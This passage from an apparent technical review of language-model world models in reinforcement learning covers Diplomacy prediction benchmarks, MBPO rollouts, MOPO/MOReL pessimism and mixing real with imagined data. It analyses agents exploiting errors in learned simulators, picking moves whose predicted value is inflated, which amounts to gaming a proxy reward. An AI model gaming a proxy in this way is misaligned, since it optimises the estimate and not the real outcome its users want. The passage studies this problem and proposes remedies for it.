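| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 55.8% | 50.8% | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 18.2% | 34.2% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 41.0% | 41.4% | 83.6% | 39.8% |

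When the models were given only the agent's orders, three of the four predicted a success rate for plans about twice the real one. GPT-6-Luna's 18.2% is low partly because it often produced invalid boards, which counted as failures. The replay is a harsh test, since an agent would normally look at the real board again before each move.

DipNet played each imagined board as if it were real and was not searching for weaknesses in the models, so the high success rates probably come from imagined opponents who resisted too little. The test also doesn't strictly show a reversal, because the researchers did not use the models to score the plans made in the engine.

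A second experiment comes closer to exploitation. At every movement phase, the agent considered several sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the highest predicted score, which counted supply centres plus a small bonus for surviving units. When the model's input included the opponents' orders, the agent's real gains grew with the number of candidates. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 transitions was nearly as useful as the game engine. When the same model's input included only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept growing up to 32 candidates, but the real gain did not.

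Choosing the move with the highest estimate can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose all the candidate moves are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one supply centre. The highest of ten estimates will be about 1.5 centres too high on average, and the highest of 32 will be about 2.1 too high, so considering more moves increases the overestimate without leading to a better move.

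The models were also poor at isolating the effect of the agent's own choice. Ni and colleagues made changes to the agent's orders that did not affect the real next board. The two fine-tuned models predicted a difference in 51.5% and 59.6% of cases when they were not given the opponents' orders, and in 33.1% and 29.4% when they were. Some of the apparent benefit of a move therefore came only from a change in what the model predicted the opponents would do.

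### Short rollouts

Model-based policy optimisation, or MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits how long errors can build up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the procedure:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. The program picks stored real states and simulates a few steps from each, using the current policy.
3. A model-free algorithm trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps, often with 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one.

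*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the choice of k, the number of simulated steps. MBPO's guarantee on the real return includes a model-error penalty that grows in proportion to k. It also includes penalties that shrink as k grows, for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. If the model is accurate enough, the best k is above zero.

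Short rollouts leave the effective horizon unchanged. Distant rewards still count, but the agent has to estimate them with a learned value function instead of simulating them. Lowering γ would shorten the horizon but do more harm, because the agent would almost ignore distant rewards. With γ = 0.91, a reward of 1 that is 80 steps away is worth 0.0005 now, compared with 0.45 when γ is 0.99. Short rollouts also explore only states near those the agent has visited in the real environment. A DoorKey agent that has never picked up the key is unlikely to reach the goal within five simulated steps, so it still gets no reward to learn from.

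*DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents on pages that a language model predicts. The agents did best with rollouts of at most four or five steps. Shorter rollouts ended before the agent could finish a task, and longer ones accumulated invented content. The survey by Li and colleagues reports a similar limit for planning with R-WoM, whose predictions stayed useful for up to three steps on a benchmark of desktop tasks.

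The best rollout length differs between kinds of model. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies in a world model that predicts compressed representations instead of text. It compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and the longest gave the best policies, possibly because more of the 50-step rollouts reached a success the agent could learn from. However, a robot's step is only a fraction of a movement, which is a smaller change than a step on a website, which can replace the whole page.

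In Diplomacy, returning to real states improved predictions. When the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was given only the agent's orders and had to build on its own predictions, its score for individual units was 55.4% at the fifth step. Starting each prediction from the real board raised this to 86.5%. The improvement is less impressive given that copying the current board scored 81.5% in the single-step tests.

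*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) trains an agent on new decisions made at each point in a recorded episode. A language model that can see the earlier experience makes these decisions. The method never simulates what would follow them, so the agent has no world model to exploit, but it also gets no practice in dealing with their consequences.

### Ensembles and pessimism

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, make an agent avoid situations that its model doesn't understand. They are designed for offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't check its model against reality. Both train an ensemble, meaning several models of the same environment, and use it to estimate where the predictions are uncertain. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

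r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a predicted reward of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.5 becomes 0.4. MOReL instead sends the agent to a final state with a low reward whenever the models disagree too much. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that MOReL has strong guarantees on how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

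An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction, which matters more for language models than for the small networks in these methods. Pessimism also discourages exploration. WorldCoder's agent is optimistic and tests promising guesses that a strong penalty would make it avoid. If the penalty weight λ is too high, the agent only repeats behavior already in the recorded data.

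No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested MOPO's or MOReL's approach on a language-model simulator, and adapting them would not be simple. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is easier than building an ensemble, but Ni and colleagues' results suggest that this measures consistency rather than accuracy. They repeated 17 groups of prompts with every player's orders given and random sampling turned off. GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only three groups, although the correct answer was fixed. The fine-tuned models did so in all 17, yet they still made many mistakes in the same setting. Separately trained models might reveal more, but they can also share an error. For example, five DoorKey programs written from recordings with a single key could agree perfectly while all leaving out the colour rule.

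Developers of language-model simulators have mostly tried to prevent errors instead of measuring uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe AWM, a system that keeps each simulated environment's state in a database, so every tool call becomes a query whose result a program can check. Other systems restrict what the model can output, for example to web code that a browser can display. These constraints keep the simulation consistent, but it can still follow rules that the real environment doesn't have. They also require someone to express the environment in a restricted form, such as a database or web code, which is hard for open-ended environments.

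### Fresh real data

The most direct remedy is to collect new real data, especially where the agent is currently exploiting the model. Lin and colleagues caught the harmful NanoChat change early by testing top-rated proposals, whereas the same number of random tests could easily have missed it. However, collecting real data may be slow or expensive, and it may require actions that are impossible to undo. The agent may also start exploiting another error after each correction.

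Lin and colleagues also describe a related system, WMRL, which runs some real experiments at every training step and uses the results to rescale the predicted rewards. The rescaling is monotone, so a higher prediction never gets a lower reward than a lower prediction does. This can correct predictions that are too high overall. But if the predictor rates a harmful proposal above a useful one, the rescaling can at best make their rewards equal.

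Mixing real and simulated experience lets an agent use less real data. Ni and colleagues trained policies to imitate successful Diplomacy games, some from the engine and some imagined by a language model that knew only the agent's orders. They tested each policy from 200 starting boards:

| Training games | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
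| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

Training on the half-imagined mixture worked about as well as training on 2,000 real games, with results differing by one game in 200. Training on imagined games alone worked less well, perhaps because the language model also labeled which of them had succeeded. It labeled 72.5% of its games as successes, but only 62.9% of games played from the same starting boards in the engine succeeded. Some of the supposed successes that the policy imitated would therefore probably have failed in the engine.
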